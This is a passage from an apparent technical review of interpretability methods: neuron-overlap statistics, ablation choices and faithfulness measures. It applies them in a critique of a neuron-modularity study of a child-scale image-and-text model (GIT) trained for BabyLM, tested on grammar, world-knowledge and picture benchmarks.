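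| Physical knowledge | 11, 12, 5, 13, 7, 8, 3, 1 |

With *k* = 2, the two agreement tasks share both neurons and subject-verb agreement shares none with physical knowledge, so the network looks perfectly modular. With *k* = 4, the overlaps are 75 per cent and zero. With *k* = 8, they are 75 and 63 per cent, and most of the contrast is gone. Neurons 5, 7 and 8 help with every task but are not at the top of any list, so the short lists omit them. If such general-purpose neurons were at the top, the short lists would overlap the most. Chance overlap also rises with *k*, from 5 per cent at *k* = 2 to 20 per cent at *k* = 8, and reaches 100 per cent when the lists include the whole network.

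In the large models that Han and colleagues studied, the contrast between related and unrelated tasks also shrank as the researchers kept more neurons. They tried several cut-offs, which is the best way to avoid relying on one that happens to give a good result.

Using a fixed *k* also assumes that all tasks need the same number of neurons. If one subtask depends almost entirely on ten neurons, the other 90 in its top 100 have tiny scores, and their order is largely noise. This lowers the subtask's overlap with every other task. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by adding neurons in order of score until the set passes two causal tests at the 50 per cent level. They call the resulting number of neurons *k*₅₀. Sets chosen this way differ in size, which brings back the difficulty with the Jaccard index.

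### Do related tasks group together?

With many tasks, the overlaps form a square table with one row and one column per task. A permutation test checks whether tasks in the same domain overlap more than arbitrarily grouped tasks would. The researcher subtracts the average overlap between domains from the average overlap within them, leaving out each task's overlap with itself. They then shuffle the domain labels among the tasks, so that an arithmetic task might be labeled "language", and recalculate the difference after each shuffle. The *p*-value (unrelated to the overlap *p*) is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Han and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles.

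The test has to shuffle labels among tasks because the overlaps are not independent. Forty-six tasks form 1,035 pairs, but each task appears in 45 of them, so one task with unusual neurons affects 45 overlaps. Shuffling the task labels preserves this dependence. The test also needs enough tasks to produce a small *p*-value. Four tasks split into two pairs in only three ways, so the *p*-value can't go below one in three, however clear the pattern. With two equal groups, it takes at least eight tasks in total to get below 0.05.

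A small *p*-value shows that the labels match a pattern in the overlaps, but the cause may have nothing to do with the function in question. If all the grammar tasks come from one benchmark and all the knowledge tasks from another, the two groups also differ in prompt format, typical sentence length and vocabulary, and shuffling the labels can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of function.

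Hierarchical clustering works without the labels. It starts with each task in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one remains. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, and the height at which it is cut determines the number of groups. In average linkage, the similarity between two groups is the average over all pairs with one task in each. Han and colleagues first linked each task to the five others it overlapped with most, then used average linkage and cut the tree into four groups because they had four domains in mind. Hanna and colleagues instead compared whole rows of the table, so two tasks count as similar if they overlap with the same other tasks. Clustering always returns groups, even from random numbers, and researchers often choose the number of groups based on the hypothesis they are testing.

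The adjusted Rand index measures how well the groups match the expected domains. The ordinary Rand index is the share of task pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both tasks together or by keeping them apart. Since even random groupings agree on many pairs, the adjusted version corrects for this:

ARI = (*R* − expected *R*) / (1 − expected *R*)

The adjusted index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose six tasks belong to two domains, {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and the clustering returns {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so *R* is 0.67. Random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on 0.51 of the pairs on average, which gives an adjusted index of 0.32. Misplacing one task out of six therefore lowers the index from 1 to 0.32, which makes it hard to interpret for small sets of tasks.

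The index is most informative when compared with a baseline. For their 46 tasks, Han and colleagues obtained 0.78 from neuron overlap. They also clustered the tasks by the meaning of the prompts, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, and obtained 0.39. The text of the prompts alone can therefore reproduce some of the grouping, but not all of it.

### Ways to remove a neuron

The analysis so far relies on scores for individual neurons. To test for a functional module, researchers ablate the whole set of neurons at once, and the damage they measure depends on what they substitute for the original activations.

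Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 when the subject is plural and 1.9 when it is singular. On a plural prompt, zero ablation sets the activation to 0, a change of 2.1. Mean ablation sets it to 2.0, a change of 0.1, and counterfactual ablation sets it to 1.9, a change of 0.2. Only the 0.2 difference carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The rest is a constant that later layers adapted to during training, and zero ablation removes that too. The network may then fail at agreement only because its later layers receive values that did not occur in training.

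Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "deletion" for the loss of a component's information and "spoofing" for the additional harm from a misleading replacement. To separate the two, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the particular prompt, so any harm that zero or the mean causes beyond that of the best constant must be spoofing. They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model must work out whether Mary or John received something.

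| Replacement value | Damage under the best constant, as a share of damage under this method (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value on a random other prompt (resampling) | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value on a matched prompt with other names (counterfactual) | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

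For the median component, spoofing caused about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Even mean ablation overstated the loss threefold. Zero ablation also ranked the components noticeably differently, which matters more here than the overstatement because tasks can still be compared when every effect is inflated equally.

Mean ablation can also set a neuron to a value it never takes. A neuron that is at 0 on half the prompts and at 4 on the rest has a mean of 2. If later layers respond only to values above 3, mean ablation always removes the neuron's effect, whereas resampling would set it to 4 half the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes between inserting an average activation and averaging the effects of many insertions. It favours resampling because the replacement values all come from one real input, so they form a combination the network can produce.

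The mean also depends on the prompts used to calculate it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across those prompts. A mean over agreement sentences removes the subject's number but keeps what those sentences share, including much general grammatical processing, whereas a mean over ordinary text removes both. Two studies that mean-ablate the same neurons can therefore remove different information if they use different prompts.

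Counterfactual ablation best isolates the contrast between two matched prompts because it keeps everything they have in common. But when the partner prompt has the opposite answer, the replacement also adds evidence for the wrong answer, rather than only removing evidence for the right one. In the example above, it changed the activation twice as much as mean ablation did. The method also needs a partner prompt for every item, which many benchmarks lack.

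The choice of ablation method may matter less for single MLP neurons than these results suggest. Many activation functions output values near zero for negative inputs, so zero is a common activation for such a neuron. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), an early study of image classifiers, found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their ablations of neuron sets in five language models with both methods. Across 180 combinations of model, ablated set and test task, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.86 for neurons chosen with integrated gradients and 0.80 for those chosen with relevance patching. Han and colleagues found the same broad pattern with zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

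### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Researchers express the result of an ablation as a share of the model's normal performance. Let *m* be the average logit difference between "are" and "is" on prompts with plural subjects, and *m*′ the same difference on the matching prompts with singular subjects. For example, *m* might be 3.0 and *m*′ might be −3.0.

Necessity is the share of *m* that disappears when the researcher mean-ablates the set *S*:

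Necessity = (*m* − *m* with *S* at its mean) / *m*

Yao and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the neurons in *S* the activations they have on the singular prompt, and checking how far the answer moves towards "is":

Sufficiency = (*m* − *m* with *S* swapped) / (*m* − *m*′)

Faithfulness reverses the intervention. The set *S* keeps its normal activations, and the researcher replaces everything outside it with values from the singular prompt:

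Faithfulness = (*m* with only *S* intact − *m*′) / (*m* − *m*′)

If mean ablation lowers *m* from 3.0 to 1.2, necessity is 60 per cent. If the swap lowers it to 0.6, sufficiency is 40 per cent. If *S* alone brings the score from −3.0 up to −1.8, faithfulness is 20 per cent. If a network only added up its neurons' contributions, and these were opposite for singular and plural, the three figures would be equal. They differ in practice because neurons depend on one another. After a swap, neurons outside *S* can still respond to the change and pass it on, but in a faithfulness test they can't, so *S* has to include the whole route from input to answer. Yao and colleagues prefer sufficiency because it is hard to say what belongs to "everything else" when *S* is a single component.

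If a model has spare capacity, a set of neurons can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, because other neurons take over when the set is removed. A set is necessary but not sufficient when it performs a step the task requires but accomplishes little on its own.

These measures can contradict overlap. In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for the Mary-and-John task that contained at least 90 per cent of the components in a circuit other researchers had worked out by hand, but its faithfulness was zero. A single missing connection can be enough to disable a circuit. They also tested how well each task's circuit performed on other tasks, which they call cross-task faithfulness. The circuits for matching capitals to countries and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had a Jaccard index of 0.58, counted in attention heads and MLP blocks. The category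 circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Over all pairs, overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, so very high and very low overlaps are fairly reliable guides to cross-task faithfulness, but moderate overlaps, where most of the interesting cases lie, are not.

### Testing every task's neurons on every task

Showing a double dissociation between families of tasks requires a full table of ablations. The researcher ranks neurons using some of each task's items and keeps the rest for testing. Li and Subramani split their prompts this way, using 1,000 to find circuits and 200 to measure accuracy. Each task's top neurons form a source set. The researcher removes one source set at a time, measures accuracy on every target task, and records the accuracy losses in a square table. Klerings and colleagues measured only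 the diagonal of this table for visual question answering, removing each subtask's neurons and testing that same subtask. This can show that the neurons matter for the subtask, but not that they matter more for it than for other subtasks.

The grid also needs a control, because removing any 100 neurons may do some harm. Li and Subramani remove a random set of the same size and build the comparison into their measure of necessity:

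Necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without *S*) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 80 per cent, but 76 per cent without the random neurons and 50 per cent without *S*, necessity is (76 − 50)/80, or about 33 per cent. The random set comes from outside *S* and matches its component types. For neurons, it makes sense to match layers too, because the top neurons often cluster in a few layers. A random set is still an easy comparison, because most of its neurons probably do little on any task. The top neurons for an unrelated task are a stricter comparison, and the grid already includes them.

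The invented accuracies below show three possible outcomes in networks that initially perform equally well. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each task.

| Network | Neurons removed | Subject-verb agreement | Determiner-noun agreement | Physical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| All three | Random | 89 | 89 | 74 |
| A | Subject-verb | 60 | 66 | 74 |
| A | Determiner-noun | 67 | 61 | 73 |
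| A | Physical | 88 | 89 | 55 |
| B | Subject-verb | 62 | 70 | 56 |
| B | Determiner-noun | 69 | 63 | 57 |
| B | Physical | 68 | 69 | 55 |
| C | Subject-verb | 60 | 88 | 74 |
| C | Determiner-noun | 89 | 61 | 74 |
| C | Physical | 89 | 89 | 55 |

Network A has a module for agreement. Removing either agreement set damages both agreement tasks and spares physical knowledge, while removing the physical set does the reverse. In network B, removing any set damages every task far more than removing random neurons does, so the top neurons are important but general. A and B are hard to tell apart from the diagonal alone. Network C uses separate neurons for each of the three tasks. It is highly modular in one sense, but it has no module for agreement, because the two agreement tasks, which a linguist would consider closely related, don't share neurons.

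Han and colleagues leave out the diagonal, where the source and target are the same task. They compare pairs of tasks from the same domain with pairs from different domains, 2,070 combinations in total. That comparison would identify network A but not network C. Li and Subramani include the diagonal. Their specificity gap is the loss on a task when its own neurons are removed, minus the average loss when another task's neurons are removed. For subject-verb agreement, the gap is 17.5 points in network A, 6.5 in B and 29 in C. It is larger in C than in A because removing the other agreement task's neurons in A also causes a substantial loss, which raises the average being subtracted. A large specificity gap is therefore evidence of narrow specialisation and may count against a broader module.

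The result also depends on the size of the units removed. Using integrated gradients, Li and Subramani found an average gap of 0.7 points for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 29.4 points for circuits made of neurons in the same five models. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and removing it disrupts everything those neurons do. The same grid works for directions in the activations.

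Researchers can also use ablation to interpret a partial overlap. Li and Subramani divided the circuits for each pair of tasks into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and removed each separately. They did this only for heads and blocks, and removing the shared part hurt performance most on every task except addition. If two grammar subtasks shared 20 neurons and had 80 exclusive ones each, the same procedure would show whether removing the 20 hurts performance more than removing the 80, which can't be determined from the overlap alone.

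Child-scale models are harder to test this way because removing neurons can't do much measurable damage to a task the model can barely do. The main model in Klerings and colleagues' neuron analysis scored 52.3 per cent on EWoK, the test of world knowledge, where guessing gives 50. Removing its grammar neurons could lower that score by only about two points before the model was guessing. With 1,000 test items, the margin of error is about three points either way, so world knowledge would look unharmed whichever neurons the researcher removed. Measuring necessity with the logit difference doesn't solve this, because a model that is nearly guessing may have an average difference close to zero, and dividing by it makes the result unstable. A convincing double dissociation needs tasks from both families that the model can do.

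## Which neurons a child-scale model uses for different text tasks

The claim that child-scale models are highly modular rests mainly on one network trained on 100 million words. Klerings and colleagues ranked its neurons separately for six kinds of grammar item and eleven kinds of question about the world, then compared the top 100 for each. The world-knowledge lists were largely the same, the grammar lists mostly differed, and the two groups shared few neurons. But the network performed very poorly on the world-knowledge test, and one of the grammar lists came from only 34 items, so these overlaps are weaker evidence of modularity than they first appear.

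### A language model that also takes images

The network is a Generative Image-to-text Transformer (GIT), one of two baseline designs that the BabyLM organisers supplied for image-and-text training in 2024. Its image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and its text decoder is an ordinary transformer language model. The decoder uses the image vectors as part of the context for predicting the next word (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023, *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*). Without a picture, it predicts each token from the earlier text alone, so researchers can give it text-only tests. All the neurons in the analysis belong to this decoder.

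The encoder, DINOv2, had already learned from images alone, so it uses none of the word budget. Training then adjusts the encoder and the decoder together. Saha, Fahim and colleagues (2024) trained both baseline designs for *Exploring Curriculum Learning for Vision-Language Tasks* and list all 198 million of GIT's parameters as trainable. Flamingo, the other baseline, keeps its image encoder frozen, and only 169 million of its 255 million parameters change in training.

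The model learned from the organisers' 100-million-word corpus with images. Half of the words come from speech, stories and other text, and the other half from the captions in about 2.9 million image-caption pairs. Klerings and colleagues allowed up to 30 passes through the corpus. The 2024 rules permitted this, but the organisers have since set a limit of 10.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. GIT has a separate loss for each half of the corpus, and Klerings and colleagues combined them with adjustable weights:

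*L* = *w*₁ · *L*(captions) + *w*₂ · *L*(text)

In the model they label 1/0.125, *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0.125, so the caption loss counts eight times as much as the text loss. They trained image-and-text models with four weightings and language-only models with two. For each weighting, they trained three copies from different random seeds, which set a network's initial weights. The language-only models read the same captions without the pictures, which makes it easy to isolate the pictures' effect.

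Klerings and colleagues chose the 1/0.125 model for the neuron analysis and describe it as their strongest multimodal model. It scored best on two tests that require the picture, but it learned the least from speech and stories. If the loss on captions and the loss on speech and stories were about equal before weighting, captions would make up eight-ninths of the total, so the corpus resembles a child's experience more closely than the training signal does. They do not present the model as a direct stand-in for a child.

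### The grammar and world-knowledge tests

Klerings and colleagues included a sentence pair from BLiMP, the grammar test, in the neuron analysis only if both sentences begin the same way and then diverge at one critical word. This left 3,972 pairs in six subtasks. The examples below are invented, except for the first.

| BLiMP subtask | Correct and incorrect continuation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The books about Galileo *are* / *is* | 34 |
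| Irregular forms | The boy *broke* / *broken* the cup | 67 |
| Selection (whether a noun suits the verb's meaning) | The patient was thanked by the *nurses* / *bottles* | 417 |
| Anaphor agreement | The girl hurt *herself* / *himself* | 688 |
| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Anna said that the boys helped *her* / *herself* | 1,056 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | He found these *keys* / *key* | 1,710 |

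EWoK, the world-knowledge test, has 7,443 items in 11 domains, including social relations, spatial relations and the properties of materials. For example, after "Chao is making Yan's job easier", the model should assign a higher probability to "Chao is helping Yan" than to "Chao is hindering Yan". Both continuations are grammatical, so a model that has learned only grammar would score at chance. The domains range from 120 items on physical dynamics to 2,056 on the properties of agents.

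| Model | BLiMP, per cent (standard deviation) | EWoK, per cent (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Image-and-text GIT, 1/1 | 70.0 (2.03) | 51.9 (0.75) |
| Image-and-text GIT, 1/0.5 | 68.9 (1.41) | 52.7 (0.40) |
| Image-and-text GIT, 1/0.25 | 71.2 (1.34) | 52.5 (0.20) |
| **Image-and-text GIT, 1/0.125 (analysed)** | **66.3 (1.88)** | **52.3 (0.91)** |
| Language-only GIT, 1/1 | 72.0 (1.54) | 51.9 (0.39) |
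| Language-only GIT, 1/0.25 | 71.6 (1.22) | 52.6 (0.38) |
| Organisers' GIT baseline | 65.2 | 52.4 |
| Organisers' Flamingo baseline | 70.9 | 52.7 |

The standard deviations are across the three seeds, and guessing gives 50 per cent on both tests. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a BLiMP score of 66.3 would mean it knew about a third of the answers, and an EWoK score of 52.3 would mean it knew fewer than one in twenty. If the 7,443 EWoK items were independent, the sampling error would be about 1.1 points either way, so the model may have learned something relevant to EWoK, but very little.

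The analysed model has the lowest grammar score of the six that Klerings and colleagues trained. Part of the reason may be that grammar scores can peak before a model becomes good at image tests. In the learning curves for their best image-and-text model, BLiMP scores peaked early in training and then fluctuated or fell, while scores on EWoK and the image tests kept rising. Klerings and colleagues suggest this order of learning could reflect the distinction between formal and functional competence, though they call the finding preliminary.

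Models trained with and without pictures did not differ significantly on the text tests when the weighting was the same. This fits Zhuang and colleagues' earlier finding that pictures helped with some aspects of word meaning, but almost only when the training set was very small. The language-only 1/1 model would have been a better choice for studying grammar because it scored almost six points higher on BLiMP, but Klerings and colleagues report no neuron analysis for it.

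### How many neurons the decoder has

The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of neurons in the decoder, which Klerings and colleagues do not give. They released the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The default settings there, in *babylm2024-git-vision / configuration_git.py*, are six layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 18,432 in total. However, a separate settings file can override these defaults, and the size of the released model suggests that it has 12 layers.

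The weights file in Hugging Face's *babylm2024-git-vision* is 792 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is 198 million parameters, the same number Saha, Fahim and colleagues give for the baseline GIT. Judging by the frozen part of Flamingo, the baselines' image encoder has about 86 million. The vocabulary has 32,778 tokens with 768 numbers each, or another 25 million, which leaves about 87 million for everything else. One decoder layer of the listed width has about 7.1 million parameters, so 12 layers would use 85 million, close to the number remaining, while six would use only 43 million.

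The 12-layer decoder has 36,864 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 100 neurons would share 0.27 on average, half as many as with six layers.

### What the top neurons have in common

| Lists compared | Neurons shared, out of 100 | Multiple of chance, 12 layers | Multiple of chance, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWoK domains with one another | over 70 | over 258 | over 129 |
| Irregular forms with each EWoK domain | 30 | 111 | 55 |
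| Two pairs of BLiMP subtasks | about 20 | 74 | 37 |

Subtasks from different benchmarks shared few neurons, except those on irregular forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that how many neurons two tasks share depends mainly on how similar the tasks are. Whichever depth is right, all the overlaps in the table are far above what choosing neurons uniformly at random would produce, but that baseline is very easy to exceed.

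The grammar results do not suggest a single module for grammar. The six subtasks form 15 pairs, and Klerings and colleagues identify only two whose neuron lists overlap by at least 20 per cent. If the network relied on shared MLP neurons for agreement, binding and irregular verbs, the lists should overlap much more. "Highly modular" must therefore mean that the network uses a different set of neurons for each narrow subtask. Klerings and colleagues read it roughly this way, and suspect that most of these sets are specific to task formats rather than general skills.

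EWoK has the opposite pattern. Its neuron overlap is high, but the model has learned so few of the answers that the shared neurons can't be much of a module for world knowledge. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons may respond to misleading shortcuts, so they focus on other benchmarks.

The scoring method could also produce a high overlap even if the model had no relevant knowledge. Each EWoK prompt contains both sentences in random order, so a neuron that pushes the model towards whichever sentence comes second will favour the right answer on some items and the wrong one on others. These effects cancel only approximately. If such a neuron moves the output measure by 0.4 in a random direction on each item, its average over the 120 physical-dynamics items will typically be about 0.4/√120, or 0.037, which is enough to outrank a neuron that consistently adds 0.02 to the correct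 answer. If the model has few consistent neurons for EWoK, the same order-sensitive neurons could fill the top 100 in every domain.

The irregular forms task shares more neurons with EWoK than the most similar grammar subtasks share with each other. Because the EWoK lists are so alike, the eleven overlaps are closer to one result than to eleven separate ones. Klerings and colleagues attribute the overlap to the model's poor scores on these tasks, which may mean that the shared neurons encode shortcuts or irrelevant information. The shared neurons could also be general-purpose ones, which rise to the top of a list when a task has no strong neurons of its own. The overlap also shows that the two scoring formulas don't by themselves produce different lists, since the scores for irregular forms come from single words and those for EWoK from whole sentences.

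Most entries in the EWoK lists probably have nothing to do with world knowledge, so the separation between the EWoK and BLiMP lists is little evidence of a split between formal and functional competence.

### A ranking from 34 sentences

The low overlaps between grammar subtasks are easier to interpret, since the model does know some grammar, but some subtasks have few items, which makes their scores noisy. A neuron's score is an average over the items, so its random error shrinks with the square root of their number. The scores for subject-verb agreement, with 34 pairs, should therefore be about seven times as noisy as those for determiner-noun agreement, with 1,710.

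In an invented example, a neuron's true average effect is 0.05 on both kinds of agreement, and its effect varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of its score is then 0.051 for subject-verb agreement and 0.007 for determiner-noun agreement. If every neuron were equally noisy, normally distributed error alone would put about 100 of the 36,864 neurons (0.27 per cent) more than three standard errors from zero. To make the top 100, a neuron would then need a score above about 0.15 for subject-verb agreement, but only above about 0.02 for determiner-noun agreement. The neuron in the example would usually miss the first list and almost always make the second, even though it matters equally for both tasks.

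Real neurons are not equally noisy, so the size of this effect in GIT is unknown. It could be measured by splitting each subtask's items in half, ranking the neurons on each half, and comparing the two rankings. Klerings and colleagues do not report such a test, and for subject-verb agreement each half would have 17 sentence pairs. The irregular forms subtask has 67 pairs in total. A low overlap involving either subtask is therefore hard to interpret. Anaphor agreement, binding and determiner-noun agreement each have at least several hundred pairs, so low overlaps among those three would be better evidence of separate neurons.

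### Attention and the missing controls

Klerings and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, although they say that attention layers matter just as much for the decoder's output. The omission matters for grammar because attention has to carry the plural from "books" to the position of the verb. Two agreement tasks could use the same attention heads for this but different MLP neurons to favour "are" in one task and "herself" in the other. The neuron lists would then differ between the tasks without showing that they share attention heads.

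The ablation experiments covered only questions about images. The neuron lists for BLiMP and EWoK therefore rely on gradient-based estimates, without a direct test of whether the model needs those neurons for the text tasks.

The study did not repeat the measurement on an untrained network with random initial weights. Such a network would also have 100 top-scoring neurons for every task, and similar prompts may produce similar lists even before training. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) reports top-neuron overlaps from the first step of training in a different network, with about 98,000 neurons. For what the paper calls the dominant pair of tasks, the two lists of 983 neurons shared 14 per cent at that step, compared with the 1 per cent expected for random lists. The networks and list lengths differ too much for a direct comparison with GIT, but without measuring an untrained copy of GIT, nobody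 can tell how much of its 20 per cent overlap between grammar subtasks came from training.

Klerings and colleagues also did not train the same design on more data, such as a billion words, so their results can't show whether training on a child-scale amount of data makes a network more or less modular.

They also don't report how the neuron overlaps vary across seeds. They trained three copies of the 1/0.125 model, but present the overlaps as those of a single model. Repeating the analysis on the other two would show which overlaps recur. Han and colleagues compared the overlaps across six large models and found a fairly stable pattern, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.70. The average accuracy of those models was between 81 and 85 per cent in each of the four domains tested, so low accuracy in one domain was much less likely to distort the comparison.

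One well-tested example is enough to show that a network can learn specialised neurons from 100 million words, so the missing seeds matter little for that claim. But the title of the study by Klerings and colleagues makes a general statement about child-scale multimodal models, which requires evidence that other networks turn out the same way.

### The same analysis on Flamingo

Klerings and colleagues make one comparison with another network, the organisers' Flamingo baseline. Flamingo processes the image through cross-attention, using extra layers where the text positions draw on the image vectors. It also had a different training schedule. Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Looking to Learn* that the 2024 baselines made 20 passes through the text and possibly as many as 80 through the captions.

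Overall, Flamingo had a similar amount of overlap within and between benchmarks, so the general pattern is less likely to be an accident of GIT's design or of one training run. The comparison is most useful for grammar, where Flamingo scored 70.9 per cent, well above chance and higher than the analysed GIT.

GIT's overlap of more than 70 per cent on EWoK did not carry over to Flamingo, where only some of the EWoK domains shared many neurons. Both models learned from the same kind of corpus and scored almost the same on EWoK, 52.3 per cent for GIT and 52.7 for Flamingo. If GIT's shared neurons were a mechanism that models need to answer questions about the world, Flamingo should have had a similar one or scored lower. The difference suggests that the high overlap is peculiar to GIT or to how its neurons respond to the prompts.

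### Follow-up work on BabyLM models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the neuron analysis on another BabyLM model, and later BabyLM papers mostly take up other parts of the study. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) cites the study as evidence that training on images weakens a model on text-only tasks, and explores whether blending the weights of a multimodal model with those of a language-only one can help. The study's evidence for this weakness is slight. Klerings and colleagues' language-only models scored 2.0 and 0.4 points higher on BLiMP than their image-and-text models with the same weightings, and the researchers did not consider the differences significant.

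Ganescu and colleagues restate the finding that the models are highly modular, but their own experiments concern a different kind of specialisation. They gave a small image-and-text model a gate that sets, for each word, how much the model draws on the picture. The gate gave more weight to the picture for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words. This difference between word classes does not show whether the model uses different neurons for different tasks.

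Across 14 versions of their model, accuracy ranged from 70.3 to 75.0 per cent on BLiMP and from 49.7 to 51.7 per cent on EWoK. Researchers could therefore repeat the grammar analysis on a model that is considerably better at grammar than the one Klerings and colleagues examined, using more agreement sentences and several seeds. The EWoK scores of all 14 versions are too low for a fair comparison between grammar and world knowledge.

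## How adding images changes which neurons are used

The grammar and world-knowledge tests use no pictures, although half of the words in GIT's training data came with one. Klerings and colleagues therefore also ranked the decoder's neurons on three picture tests, running each test once with the pictures and once with the text alone. The two runs gave largely different lists of top neurons, and the researchers concluded that pictures activate distinct mechanisms in the part of the model that processes language. Two problems weaken the evidence for this. On two of the tests, the model can't do the task without the picture, so the top neurons from the text-only run don't support any skill. On the third, removing the top neurons from the text-only run also makes the model's answers worse when the picture is included.

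### Three picture tests

Each VQA (Visual Question Answering) item pairs a photograph with a question about it, such as "Is this photo in color?", and the model must prefer the right answer to seven wrong ones. Winoground pairs a picture with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". MMStar is a multiple-choice test whose compilers manually removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

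Klerings and colleagues ran the same text through GIT's decoder with and without the image vectors, scored every MLP neuron under both conditions, and kept the top 100 for each subtask. For VQA, they compared the logit of the right answer with that of the first single-token wrong answer. For the other two tests, they put both candidate texts in the prompt, in random order, and compared the texts' summed logits, as they had for EWoK.

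MMStar's questions come in six categories. The labels in VQA and Winoground were too fine-grained to use, so the researchers had ChatGPT-4o merge them into ten groups for VQA and nine for Winoground. The groups differ greatly in size. VQA has 4,894 questions about whether something is present or true but only 27 about counting, and the smallest Winoground group has 12 items.

| Test | Guessing | GIT with pictures | GIT without | Flamingo with pictures | Flamingo without |
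|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 12.5 | 52.6 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.0 |
| Winoground | 50 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| MMStar | about 25 | 26.7 | 22.6 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

The scores are percentages, and those for GIT are averages over the three copies of the 1/0.125 model. On VQA, GIT keeps nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing when the picture is missing. GIT models trained only on language scored 48.0 and 49.4. Evidently, the wording alone makes one answer likely for many VQA questions. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, give such single-modality shortcuts as one reason why learning from images and text together is hard. This GIT model had the best Winoground score of any entry that year.

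### Which neurons the picture tests share

Adding images increased the overlap between the top neurons for different tests. Without images, MMStar and Winoground subtasks shared at most 30 per cent of their top neurons. With images, some pairs shared 40 to 60 per cent. The overlap between VQA and each of the other two tests also rose. Within VQA, many pairs of subtasks shared over 70 per cent of their top neurons, and images mostly increased the overlap, but some pairs of Winoground subtasks shared fewer neurons when images were added.

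For both Winoground and MMStar, the lists of neurons used with and without images overlapped very little. Klerings and colleagues call this their most surprising result, because the text is identical in both conditions and all the neurons belong to the text decoder.

Some neurons may help the decoder use image vectors whatever the question is, which would explain both findings. These neurons would reach the top of every list when the model is tested with images and drop out when it is tested without them. GIT would then have something like an image module that several tasks share. However, the same pattern could arise if the text-only lists were mostly noise, and there is a specific reason to expect that for Winoground.

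### Neurons for a task the model cannot do

Winoground items come in pairs of pictures that share the same two captions. In one pair, the first picture shows plants around a lightbulb and the second shows a lightbulb around some plants. BabyLM researchers score each picture separately. A model without access to the pictures must choose the same caption both times, so it gets one right and one wrong. Its accuracy is exactly 50 per cent however good it is, which is why the result did not vary between random seeds.

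The same cancellation affects the neuron scores. Let *L*(A) and *L*(B) be the summed logits of the two captions, and let Δ be the change caused by patching one neuron. The output measure is *L*(A) − *L*(B) for one picture and *L*(B) − *L*(A) for its partner. Without the pictures, and with the captions in the same order in both prompts, the two effects add up to zero:

Δ[*L*(A) − *L*(B)] + Δ[*L*(B) − *L*(A)] = 0

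A neuron that adds 0.4 to the preference for "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" therefore scores 0.4 on one item and −0.4 on the other. The cancellation is incomplete because the captions are ordered randomly. In about half of the pairs, the correct caption is in the same position in both prompts, which leaves the neuron's effect on the preference for whichever caption comes first. This remainder is positive or negative depending on the random order, so its expected value is also zero.

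Every neuron in the decoder therefore has an expected score of zero on text-only Winoground. The top 100 rank highest because they are sensitive to caption order and the random draw happened to favour them. This assumes that the researchers averaged signed scores and replaced each activation with a constant, such as zero or the mean. If they averaged absolute values instead, the list would contain neurons that affect the choice between captions in either direction, whether or not they help the model choose correctly.

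Order-sensitive neurons would probably be mostly the same in every Winoground subtask. When images were added, neurons that respond to the content could have displaced them, which may be why some subtasks then shared fewer neurons.

MMStar has no exact cancellation of this kind, but GIT scores slightly below chance on it without pictures. With pictures it scores 26.7 per cent, which is still hard to distinguish from chance because a test of 1,225 questions has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Researchers who study circuits usually exclude tasks on which a model scores near chance. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), for example, considers only tasks on which a model is reasonably accurate, because a circuit is meaningful only for behaviour the model reliably shows.

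The low overlap between the two versions of Winoground and MMStar is therefore expected whether or not pictures change the mechanism. Some of the rise in neuron sharing between the two tests may have the same cause, since two noisy lists would have little in common beyond a few order-sensitive neurons.

### VQA and the Flamingo exception

VQA allows a fairer comparison, because GIT answers almost as many questions correctly without the picture as with it. Klerings and colleagues again found little overlap between GIT's lists of neurons for the two conditions. This is their best evidence that the decoder processes the same question differently when it is given a picture.

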